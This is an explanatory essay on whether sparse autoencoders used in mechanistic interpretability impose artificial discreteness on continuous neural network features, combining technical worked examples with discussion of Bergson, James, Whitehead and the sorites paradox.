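# Do Sparse Autoencoders Impose Artificial Discreteness on Neural Networks?

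## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a network's activations?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It rewrites each signal, a long list of continuously varying numbers, as a short sum of units from a fixed list. Researchers hope each unit will represent something meaningful, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Korean text, or security holes in computer code. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, and has been a standard tool there since about 2023. A persistent objection is that some of what a network represents may be continuous, like a position along a line or a shade of colour, and a list of separate units might divide it into pieces that the network never had. Whether this happens depends on the details of the method.

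### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation also carries information about the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small model whose activations had 512 numbers, each the output of one artificial neuron.

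Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

But a neuron is only one axis of the space in which activations live, and a network may well store its information along other lines. Call a property or quantity that the network itself represents a feature. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. If features with strengths f₁, f₂, … have directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation is

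f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built their account on this idea, citing among other things the finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". They add that the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, and that only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear.

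Researchers still don't know how far the hypothesis holds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which directions best describe every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. They find decent support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They accordingly define a feature loosely, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, such as a direction or a curved surface. In 2022, researchers more or less assumed that a feature was a direction. Much of the later argument about sparse autoencoders comes from the difference between these two definitions.

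A second hypothesis, superposition, explains why the neurons look so muddled. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. In superposition, the network stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so the network can fit many more features if it can tolerate some interference, which means that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others.

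*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength t and the other two are absent, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features are present equally, though, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. The method therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur on the same input.

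Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in toy networks that they trained on synthetic data. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, as Shi and colleagues show with an example of two perpendicular features in two dimensions. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though their directions are still perpendicular.

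### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, it makes sense to try to recover that set. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder finds an approximate solution with little compute.

The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength z for every unit on the list. In the original version, for unit number i,

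zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned vector of weights, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction r:

r = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, a fixed vector that usually has length one, and c is a constant offset. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, which normally holds many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average, over millions or billions of activations:

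‖x − r‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It uses the sum of the units' strengths as a substitute for the number of active units, because that number changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every strength and double every direction, lowering the penalty without reducing the number of active units.

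Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call a sparse autoencoder's units features, and this usage is still common. Shi and colleagues call them latents, because the method is supposed to establish that the units match the network's features. Their term is better, and it is nearly indispensable for the question of artificial discreteness, because it distinguishes the tool's units from the network's features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

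A small example shows what the penalty does. Take a dictionary of three directions in a plane, and suppose someone has labelled them:

- "dog": (1, 0)
- "young": (0, 1)
- "puppy": (0.8, 0.6)

Now suppose the activation is (2.4, 1.8). It equals 3 times "puppy", and it also equals 2.4 times "dog" plus 1.8 times "young". Both reconstructions are exact, so the squared error is zero and only the penalty differs. The strengths add up to 3 with "puppy" and to 4.2 with "dog" and "young", so the loss is lower for "puppy". A blend of all three also has a higher loss than "puppy" alone. With "puppy" at strength s, the remainder is 2.4 − 0.8s of "dog" and 1.8 − 0.6s of "young", so the strengths add up to 4.2 − 0.4s. This total falls until s reaches 3, where the other two latents are at zero.

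That calculation doesn't depend on how the network produced the vector. The network might have stored "dog" and "young" as two independent features that happened to be active together, and with this dictionary the loss would still be lower for "puppy". But training also determines which directions are in the dictionary, and this limits the problem. If the two features varied independently, activations would scatter over the whole quadrant, and a direction for one ratio of the two would reduce the loss less often.

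### Which latents are active

The encoder computes one score per latent and applies a rule to the scores, rather than searching through decompositions as in the last example. Suppose the encoder's weights start out as a copy of the decoder directions, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) recommends. With the offsets at zero, the scores for (2.4, 1.8) are 2.4 for "dog", 1.8 for "young" and 3 for "puppy".

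All three scores are positive, so ReLU leaves all three latents on, and the reconstruction is (4.8, 3.6), twice what it should be. Training has to adjust the encoder's weights and offsets until ReLU sets the unneeded latents to zero.

TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues adopted from earlier work, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, only "puppy" stays active, at strength 3, and the reconstruction is exact.

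*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. If every threshold is 2.5, "puppy" is again the only active latent, with a score of 3. The number of active latents can vary from token to token under JumpReLU, whereas TopK has the same budget for every token.

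Both newer rules also remove shrinkage, a bias in the original method that makes every active latent too weak. For the "puppy" latent alone, minimising (3 − z)² + λz gives z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the strength is 2.8 instead of the correct 3. TopK needs no penalty on strengths, and JumpReLU training penalises the number of active latents instead, using an estimated slope because the count has no usable one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), one of the main public collections of sparse autoencoders, uses JumpReLU and covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

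The dictionaries have become very large. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 latents. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Sparse autoencoders therefore lose information, and some of the loss may be unrelated to discreteness.

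### Four senses of "discrete"

The complaint that sparse autoencoders make things discrete can refer to four different properties of the method, and they have different causes.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a finite list of directions, and a researcher chooses its length before training. Every reconstruction draws on this same list, however finely the represented quantity varies. Shi and colleagues accordingly warn against treating a dictionary's size as a count of features, since 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. A bigger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting). Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly, by placing latents densely throughout the space, but would be completely uninteresting.

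Another is the threshold that turns each latent on or off, which works differently under each of the three rules. Under ReLU, a latent's strength rises continuously from zero as its score passes the threshold, though its slope changes abruptly there. Under JumpReLU, the strength jumps. With a threshold of 2.5, the "puppy" latent goes from 0 to just above 2.5 and never takes a value in between. Under TopK, a latent can switch off because another latent's score has risen, even if its own score hasn't changed.

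The autoencoder outputs a handful of directions with strengths, but no verbal labels. According to Barez and colleagues, automated pipelines currently produce the labels by collecting the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and inferring a concept from them. The resulting label can be more sharply defined than the latent. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fairly precise phrase, but the latent that Templeton and colleagues gave that name also responds to other things. Its strongest activations are essentially all mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. They list several possible reasons. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence or how central an example is to the concept, or the dictionary may have separated the features badly. They don't decide between these explanations, and a short label doesn't show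 that the question is open.

Finally, the autoencoder treats each token separately. The encoder receives one activation and returns one set of strengths, and no term in the standard loss compares a token with its neighbours. Although the network has already put context into each activation, the autoencoder represents a process that develops over a whole sentence as a separate list of strengths for each token. A TopK variant called BatchTopK does consider activations together during training, when it picks the largest scores across a whole batch. After training, it uses a single fixed threshold so that the result for one input doesn't depend on the others.

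None of the four properties makes a latent binary. Halving the activation in the example to (1.2, 0.9) halves the "puppy" score to 1.5. An encoder with ReLU and no offset would output 1.5, although JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5 would output zero. So a single latent can track a continuous quantity, provided the quantity makes the activation longer or shorter along one direction.

### Curves that no single direction can follow

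Some quantities might change the activation's direction rather than its length. Researchers say that as such a quantity varies, the activations lie on a manifold, which here means a smooth curve or surface. The manifold is often a working assumption, because the data are always a finite set of points and researchers have to fit the curve or surface to them.

The word "one-dimensional" is ambiguous, and people on both sides of the dispute use it. It can mean that one number is enough to pick out any point in a set, or that the whole set lies on a straight line. A circle, the standard example, is one-dimensional only in the first sense. The angle θ picks out any of its points (cos θ, sin θ), but the circle spans two dimensions. The curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) also needs only θ, but it spans four. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reported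 that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in roughly this kind of circle, each inside a two-dimensional plane.

A latent can only add a positive multiple of its decoder direction. The points it can reach by itself form a ray from the offset c, and a ray from the centre of a circle meets the circle once. Changing the latent's strength moves the reconstruction inwards or outwards, but representing a different value of the quantity requires moving around the circle. To reconstruct the whole circle, the dictionary needs several latents, either a small group that combine at every point or a larger number that are each active on one stretch of the curve, which is called tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats the outcome as a problem of allocating a fixed total of latents among features to minimise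 the overall loss.

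## Why do interpretability researchers want separate units?

Researchers use dictionaries of fixed directions to split activations into parts that a person can study one at a time. Such a dictionary seems awkward if, for example, a network stores the days of the week in a circle. Researchers have given several reasons for wanting separate parts, and these reasons require different kinds of parts.

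### Variables in a compiled program

The best-known argument comes from Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he compared a trained network to a compiled computer program. The network's parameters correspond to the program's binary code, its architecture to the processor that runs the code, and its activations to the program's memory.

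Olah thinks interpreting a neural network's activations is nearly the same task as working out the variables in a binary. Someone who reverse engineers a binary has no variable names and may not even know where in memory one variable ends and the next begins, so they have to divide the memory into variables and then work out what each one means. Until they do, a line such as y = x + 5 means little, because they don't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a network's parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so nobody can interpret the parameter without interpreting the activations on either side.

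Olah argues that researchers need to divide activations into parts because of the curse of dimensionality, which is that the volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. If each neuron in a 512-neuron layer could only be high or low, the layer would have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible activations, far too many to inspect. If a researcher could understand each neuron separately, 512 descriptions would cover all of these activations. But real neurons are mostly polysemantic, so researchers have to look for other units that can be understood separately.

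Olah doubts that the portion of the space reached by real inputs is small enough for this to solve the problem, though he once found the idea promising. In a photograph, for example, almost any object could enter from any side of the frame, and each possibility adds a way for the input to vary. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or only the neighbourhood of a single input. Some very simple networks can also be rewritten without the hidden activations, but Bricken and colleagues point out that this fails even for a one-layer model with an ordinary layer of neurons. They saw no way to understand or search such a space unless it splits into independent components.

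This argument is about what researchers need, which networks may not have. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false.

### What an independent part can look like

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a more exact version of the requirement, which they call independent additivity. Let z₁, z₂, … be the contributions of the active latents, and let e(z) be an explanation of z. The condition is

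e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Explanations in words can be added by putting the words together, as in "big blue bouncy ball". If the explanations of separate latents can't be added, even approximately, the reader has to know how the latents interact. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, not counting larger combinations.

A part can contain more than one direction and still meet the condition. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow trees of latents, in which a "child" latent can be active only if its "parent" is, and groups of directions that are active together. A reader then has to understand each group as a whole, but can do so without looking at the others.

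The circle of weekdays shows the difference. If a point's first coordinate is 0.5, its angle could be 60 or 300 degrees, which are different places on the circle, so a reader needs the second coordinate too. The reader doesn't need to know whether the text is in French or whether it mentions a bridge. The plane that contains the circle can therefore be an independent part even though neither of its axes is. (The axes are also arbitrary, since any rotation of them would describe the same circle equally well.)

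Separate parts can also take continuous values. A variable in a program can hold a temperature with several decimal places, or the three numbers that specify a colour. A reverse engineer who found the temperature variable would have no reason to replace it with "cold", "mild" and "hot". Olah's examples of interpretable directions in word vectors include one from large to small. In a later essay, *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described families of similar features that differ in one variable, such as orientation, scale or hue. Olah treats such a family as many features with an organising pattern, but it could also be described as a single feature with a continuous value.

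In a 2022 essay, Olah prefers to define features as whatever independent units a representation decomposes into, but admits that this is fuzzier than the alternatives. Olah finds it unsatisfactory to define a feature as a meaningful property that people can articulate, because this excludes features that humans don't understand. Calling any function of the input a feature is too permissive, since a detector for "car and cat" would then count as much as a detector for cars. Olah's preferred definition doesn't specify how many dimensions a unit has.

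Early versions of the linear representation hypothesis required features to be one-dimensional. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) regard that requirement as refuted but keep the rest of the hypothesis. So the case for decomposition doesn't depend on features being one-dimensional, although an ordinary sparse autoencoder still decomposes activations only into single directions.

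### Listing features for safety

Decomposition also attracts researchers who want guarantees about AI systems. Ordinary testing measures how a model behaves on average over a sample of inputs, but a claim such as "this model will never lie to us" also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Olah suggests that enumerating a complete set of features might let researchers make claims about all of a model's behaviour.

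A model that can follow a detective story has to represent lying, so searching the list for a "lying" feature and finding none wouldn't be a realistic test. Researchers would instead have to show that the features for deception never take part in certain computations, such as those that produce the model's own answers. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

Unlike Olah's argument from variables, this plan needs a complete list of features, because one missing dangerous feature could undo the guarantee. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* says that the plan relies on a version of that hypothesis, and that the hypothesis is probably false in its strong forms.

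Continuous features wouldn't necessarily defeat the plan. A programmer can list "temperature" as one variable and check what the program does over its whole range. A list of "cold", "mild" and "hot" might be worse for safety, because a check of "hot" could miss a fault that appears only between 31 and 32 degrees. There are too many features to check individually, so Olah hopes that grouping them into families will make the list manageable. A family with a continuous variable would suit this purpose quite well.

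Completeness is harder to achieve because a dictionary has a fixed length, while the number of possible concepts may be infinite. Nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most general or most common concepts in the network. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but its 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The reconstruction might still carry information about the missing boroughs, since several broader latents can together identify one place, but someone reading the list of latents would find no entry for them.

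The training text also affects which concepts a dictionary captures. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general text usually lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, whereas dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text had them. Refusal is presumably one of the concepts safety researchers most want to find. When a concept is missing, they can't tell from the dictionary alone whether the network lacks it too, and may have to retrain the dictionary with different settings.

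### Explanation as compression

Another argument starts from the idea that understanding data means finding a shorter description of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the example of an ideal pendulum. One can store an equation and the starting conditions instead of recording the pendulum's position at every moment. Random noise can't be shortened this way because it has no regularities.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey apply this to sparse autoencoders by imagining that one person has to send activations to another. The sender transmits the latents' strengths for each activation, and also the decoder:

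description length = bits for the strengths + bits for the decoder

The minimum-description-length criterion selects the autoencoder with the shortest description among those whose loss is below some tolerance ε. With a large dataset and a dictionary of moderate size, the strengths account for most of the bits, because the sender transmits the decoder only once.

The "dog", "young" and "puppy" latents show how this differs from sparsity. Suppose that "dog" and "young" are simply on or off, and that each is on for 10 per cent of tokens. A latent that is on with probability p costs, on average,

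H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. At 10 per cent this is 0.47 bits, so the two latents together cost 0.94. Now add a "puppy" latent for tokens that have both properties, and let the other two fire only when their property occurs alone.

| How often the two properties occur together | Average active latents, without and with "puppy" | Bits per token, without and with "puppy" |
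|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| 9% of tokens (strongly correlated) | 0.20 and 0.11 | 0.94 and 0.60 |

The extra latent always reduces the number of active latents, but it shortens the description only if the properties occur together often enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy model of this kind to argue that description length can limit feature splitting that adds no useful distinction.

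They also tried the criterion on small images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The shortest descriptions used latents that looked like pen strokes. Denser codes used point-like fragments, and sparser ones used latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset.

The paper gives a rough calculation for language models. If L of D latents are active and each strength takes B bits, describing the activation for one token takes at most about L(B + log₂ D) bits. An autoencoder for GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, had 65 active latents out of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, that takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the activation's 768 numbers directly. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, for which the paper gives a figure of 13,993 bits. The paper's formula gives about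 2,006 bits, and the higher figure seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them.

With the correction, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest code, but its lead over the sparse extreme is much smaller. As the paper acknowledges, the comparison also makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because its reconstructions explained only 93 per cent of the variance while the alternatives lose nothing. The better objection to the sparse extreme is that its decoder would need an entry for every sequence, and the formula doesn't count the decoder's size.

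Compression does not favour discrete units in general. The pendulum's position is continuous, and it compresses extremely well. The formula also includes B bits for each active latent's strength, so it allows graded values. Ayonrinde and colleagues expect trees and groups of directions to need fewer bits in some cases, because a child latent needs no bits while its parent is off. Researchers have since used description length to judge block-sparse methods, whose units have several dimensions.

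A short description may also be useless to a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original file, so they count only compressions that help people understand. Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to identify good dictionaries by their total information. This measure generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed, and some autoencoders with hundreds of active latents had lower total information than sparser ones.

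### Finding concepts that nobody has specified

Someone who already knows which concept to look for may not need a dictionary. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) reviews two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not outperform simpler methods. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B did no better than those that used its activations. In the other evaluation, which used 500 concepts, prompting and further training were both more successful than steering with a latent at getting a model to write about a given concept. The classification result isn't very surprising, because an encoder computes the latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack.

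All of those tasks start with a known concept, but sometimes researchers don't know which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues give the example of asking what makes people click on a news headline. A researcher can train an autoencoder on representations of the headlines, check which latents predict clicks, and then work out what those latents respond to. Autoencoders trained on headlines had latents for protests and economic inequality. One trained on speeches in the US Congress had latents for complaints about inaction and for people named Katie or Kathryn, which few researchers would have thought to look for.

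This is probably the easiest argument for sparse dictionaries to defend, since it requires the least of them. One surprising and useful latent can justify the work, even if the dictionary misses thousands of other concepts. The latent also doesn't have to be a unit the network itself uses. In the study of how a language model counts characters to decide where to break a line, researchers used latents as clues to a quantity that varies continuously.

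Peng and colleagues define their terms in a way that favours discrete results. They define a concept as a quality, described in ordinary language, that may or may not be present, and they call a latent interpretable if its values match the presence or absence of one concept. A latent that is active on one stretch of a curve could score poorly by this standard and still be a good clue. The definition makes automatic scoring practical, but discovery doesn't require it.

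### What sparsity costs

A dictionary is less useful for any of these purposes if it leaves out much of the activation. But without a limit on active latents, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could copy its input almost exactly, and researchers would learn nothing from the copy. As the limit tightens, the latents usually become easier to read, but the reconstruction becomes less faithful to the original activation.

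In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, replacing activations in the smallest GPT-2 model with autoencoders' reconstructions reduced its performance by 10 per cent when the autoencoders had trained on data for the task, and by 40 per cent when they had trained on general text. According to the same review, a linear calculation from the original activation can predict much of the reconstruction error's direction and size, which suggests that dictionaries consistently miss some kinds of structure. These may include continuous structure, though the error figures alone don't show that.

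Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't identify a unique set of latents, because different sets can add up to the same vector. Suppose a dictionary contains the "puppy" direction twice. An activation of strength 3 could use one copy at 3, or the two copies at 1 and 2. The squared error and the original sparsity penalty are the same in both cases. Penalizing the number of active latents would favor the single copy, but in practice, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights still learn partly different dictionaries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore consider an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's, as well as its outputs.

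The newest reply to the worry about uniqueness is a mathematical proof by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a finite list, with graded strengths that are zero or positive. They also assume that the directions aren't too entangled and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the representations exactly with fewer than K active directions, and a dictionary with a shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K active directions.

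They illustrate the idea with a person whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, the person might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon work better.

The theorem assumes that networks contain such atoms, so it can't show that they do. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as a reason to doubt the assumption. It therefore derives predictions and tests them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 per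 cent of their latents, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

These results count against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, at least for embedding models, although about 30 per cent of the latents in the smaller dictionaries had no match in at least one of the larger ones. The results don't rule out continuous features, since a curve in the data could also lead different dictionaries to place latents in similar positions.

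## Do categories falsify what is continuous?

Early in the twentieth century, several philosophers argued that people misunderstand a continuous world when they mistake their concepts for its parts. They didn't write about artificial neural networks, so applying their arguments to sparse autoencoders is an inference. Their arguments also mix several objections, some of which apply to sparse autoencoders better than others.

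### Snapshots of a marching regiment

Bergson, in *Creative Evolution* (1907), compares ordinary thought to the cinematograph, an early film camera and projector. To show a regiment marching past, the camera takes a series of photographs of the soldiers in fixed positions. No photograph contains any movement, and neither does a row of them. The audience sees the soldiers march because the projector moves the film. Bergson thinks perception, thought and language work much as the cinematograph does. People take still views of a changing world and connect them with a vague, general idea of change. He says a change from yellow to green differs in kind from a change from green to blue, but people attend to the colours and apply the same general idea of change to both.

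Bergson argues that no number of additional photographs would capture the movement, because each new view between two others leaves a gap on either side of it. He makes the same point about Zeno of Elea's paradox of the arrow. Zeno argued that a flying arrow is motionless at every instant, because it has no time to move in an instant, and that it is therefore motionless throughout its flight. Bergson answers that the arrow is never *at* a point on its path. It could have stopped at one, but then it would have made two flights instead of one.

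Most mathematicians would answer Zeno differently. In calculus, an arrow can be at a definite point and still have a velocity there, because its velocity depends on its positions at nearby instants. If it covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, 0.3 metres in a hundredth, and so on, its velocity is 30 metres per second. William James knew that mathematicians define motion as the occupation of successive points at successive instants. In *Bergson and His Critique of Intellectualism*, a lecture from *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), he objected that this definition lists positions and leaves out how the body gets from one to the next. More measurements of the arrow wouldn't settle this disagreement about what motion is.

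James extends the argument to all concepts. A concept picks out one thing and excludes everything else, so motion excludes rest and the past excludes the future. In experience, he says, these opposites blend into each other, and even the present moment is partly the fading past and partly the arriving future. He compares concepts to a net, which can't lift water out of a stream however fine its mesh.

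In *An Introduction to Metaphysics*, Bergson (1903) explains why it is so tempting to assume that enough concepts put together will rebuild the thing they describe. A concept records a resemblance between one thing and others. People take the resemblance for a property of the thing, and the property for a part of it. Bergson compares concepts to a visitor's sketches of Paris. Someone who knows the city can put each sketch in its place, but someone who has never been there can't get an impression of the city from the sketches, because they are notes about Paris rather than parts of it.

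The comparison fits a sparse autoencoder less well than one might expect, because latents add up to a vector that researchers can compare with the original activation. But as the "puppy" example showed, a close match doesn't prove that the network used the same parts.

Neither Bergson nor James wanted people to give up concepts. Bergson calls the cinematographic method the only practical one, and James says that concepts let people reach in a second what they would otherwise have to work through. They object to treating a practical tool as an account of what things are.

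A smooth curve would not have satisfied Bergson either. He considers comparing a person's inner life to a colour spectrum, in which each shade passes imperceptibly into the next, and finds even this inadequate because the shades still lie side by side in space. Replacing a list of latents with a manifold may well remove some artificial boundaries, but on this reading of Bergson, researchers would still be describing a stationary trace.

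### Whitehead's discrete events

The English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead agreed with part of this. In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), he discusses seventeenth-century physicists' picture of nature, in which each bit of matter sits at a definite place and time, without any essential reference to other places and times. He considers this picture an astonishingly efficient abstraction, but thinks philosophers were wrong to treat it as the most concrete description of nature. He calls this error the fallacy of misplaced concreteness.

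Unlike Bergson, Whitehead doesn't think the intellect has to make this error. People can't think without abstractions, and reasoning from well-founded ones leads to important truths. But a fixed set of abstractions leaves things out, so people have to keep checking whether the omissions matter. By this standard, it would be legitimate to describe an activation with latents, but a fallacy to conclude, without further evidence, that the network consists of them.

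In *Process and Reality* (1929), Whitehead concludes that reality is ultimately discrete rather than continuous, writing that "the ultimate metaphysical truth is atomism". The basic items in his system are "actual occasions", events that come into being whole. His argument borrows from Zeno. Suppose that a second can come into being only after its first half has, that half only after the first quarter, and so on. Then there is no first part for the process to start with. Whitehead infers that time grows by whole stretches, which people can divide in thought even though they didn't come into being part by part. James had similarly said that "time itself comes in drops", just as a bottle empties by whole drops.

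Process philosophy, the tradition that takes events to be more basic than lasting things, doesn't entail that the world is continuous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy* describes the tradition as holding that the world fundamentally consists of momentary events. Philosophers still argue about this, and Arthur (2026) criticises Whitehead for rejecting continuous becoming and accuses him of misreading modern physics.

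Whitehead also took from physics an example of something that seems gradual but isn't. A molecule emits light energy only in whole units, which he compares to being able to walk at three or four miles per hour but not at three and a half. Finding out whether a quantity is continuous requires examining that quantity, because reflecting on change in general can't settle it.

### Four claims in one argument

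None of these philosophers put the argument in the following form, but a critic of sparse autoencoders who drew on them could say:

1. Some of what a network represents varies continuously.
2. A sparse autoencoder describes it with a finite list of separate latents.
3. A finite list of separate units can't describe continuous variation without distorting it.
4. Therefore the autoencoder distorts some of what the network represents.

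The third premise is doing most of the work, and "distorting" could mean any of these:

- Loss: the description discards differences between cases that fall under the same unit.
- Invented boundaries: the description has a dividing line where the thing itself has none.
- Reification: people take the tool's units for things that exist in the system.
- Frozen change: the description turns a process into a series of states.

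A description can lose information or invent boundaries without doing both. A weather station that rounds to the nearest degree loses the fractions, but nobody believes that nature has a boundary at 20.5 degrees. If someone divides a circle into twelve named arcs and records each point's arc and exact position within it, no information is lost, even though the twelve boundaries are invented.

The circle is the more instructive case because latents activate to varying degrees. A group of latents might preserve a position on a curve very accurately while their labels suggest a dozen unrelated concepts. Good reconstruction would then answer the objection that the autoencoder loses information, but not the objection that it invents boundaries.

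### Where does a low tone end?

James observed that two tones can each sound the same as a third and still sound different from each other. Suppose a listener hears no difference between tones less than 3 hertz apart. Tones of 440 and 442 hertz then sound the same, and so do tones of 442 and 444, but 440 and 444 sound different. In a long series of tones spaced 2 hertz apart, any boundary will separate neighbours that sound the same.

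James used the observation to argue that experience doesn't obey the logic of concepts. It also leads straight to the sorites problem, a puzzle that takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. In the original version, removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, and yet a single grain isn't a heap. A version for tones goes:

1. A tone of 200 hertz is low.
2. If a tone is low, a tone 1 hertz higher is also low.
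3. Therefore, after 1,800 steps, a tone of 2,000 hertz is low.

But 2,000 hertz is almost an octave above a soprano's high C. Each step looks harmless, and the conclusion is absurd.

Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, reply that "low" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. Others hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose "this tone is low" is completely true at 200 hertz and completely false at 1,200, and its degree of truth falls steadily from 1 to 0 in between. Each step of 1 hertz then lowers it by 0.001. The second premise is never off by more than that, but over 1,000 steps the errors add up to 1, which takes us from completely true to completely false.

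A JumpReLU threshold is the kind of exact boundary that the sorites paradox makes look arbitrary. The gradual rise of a ReLU latent looks more like a degree of truth, although its strength might mean something else, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. In either case, the sorites paradox only casts doubt on the exact position of the boundary. Low and high tones, for example, are different even if no particular frequency separates them.

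### Categories that fit what they describe

Some categories do better than this, and can be accurate without sharp boundaries, because the things they group belong together. The philosopher Richard Boyd described natural kinds such as species as clusters of properties that some mechanism holds together. Dogs mostly have fur, four legs and a bark. A three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog, and wolf-dog hybrids are hard to classify, but inheritance keeps the properties together well enough that people can predict the rest from a few.

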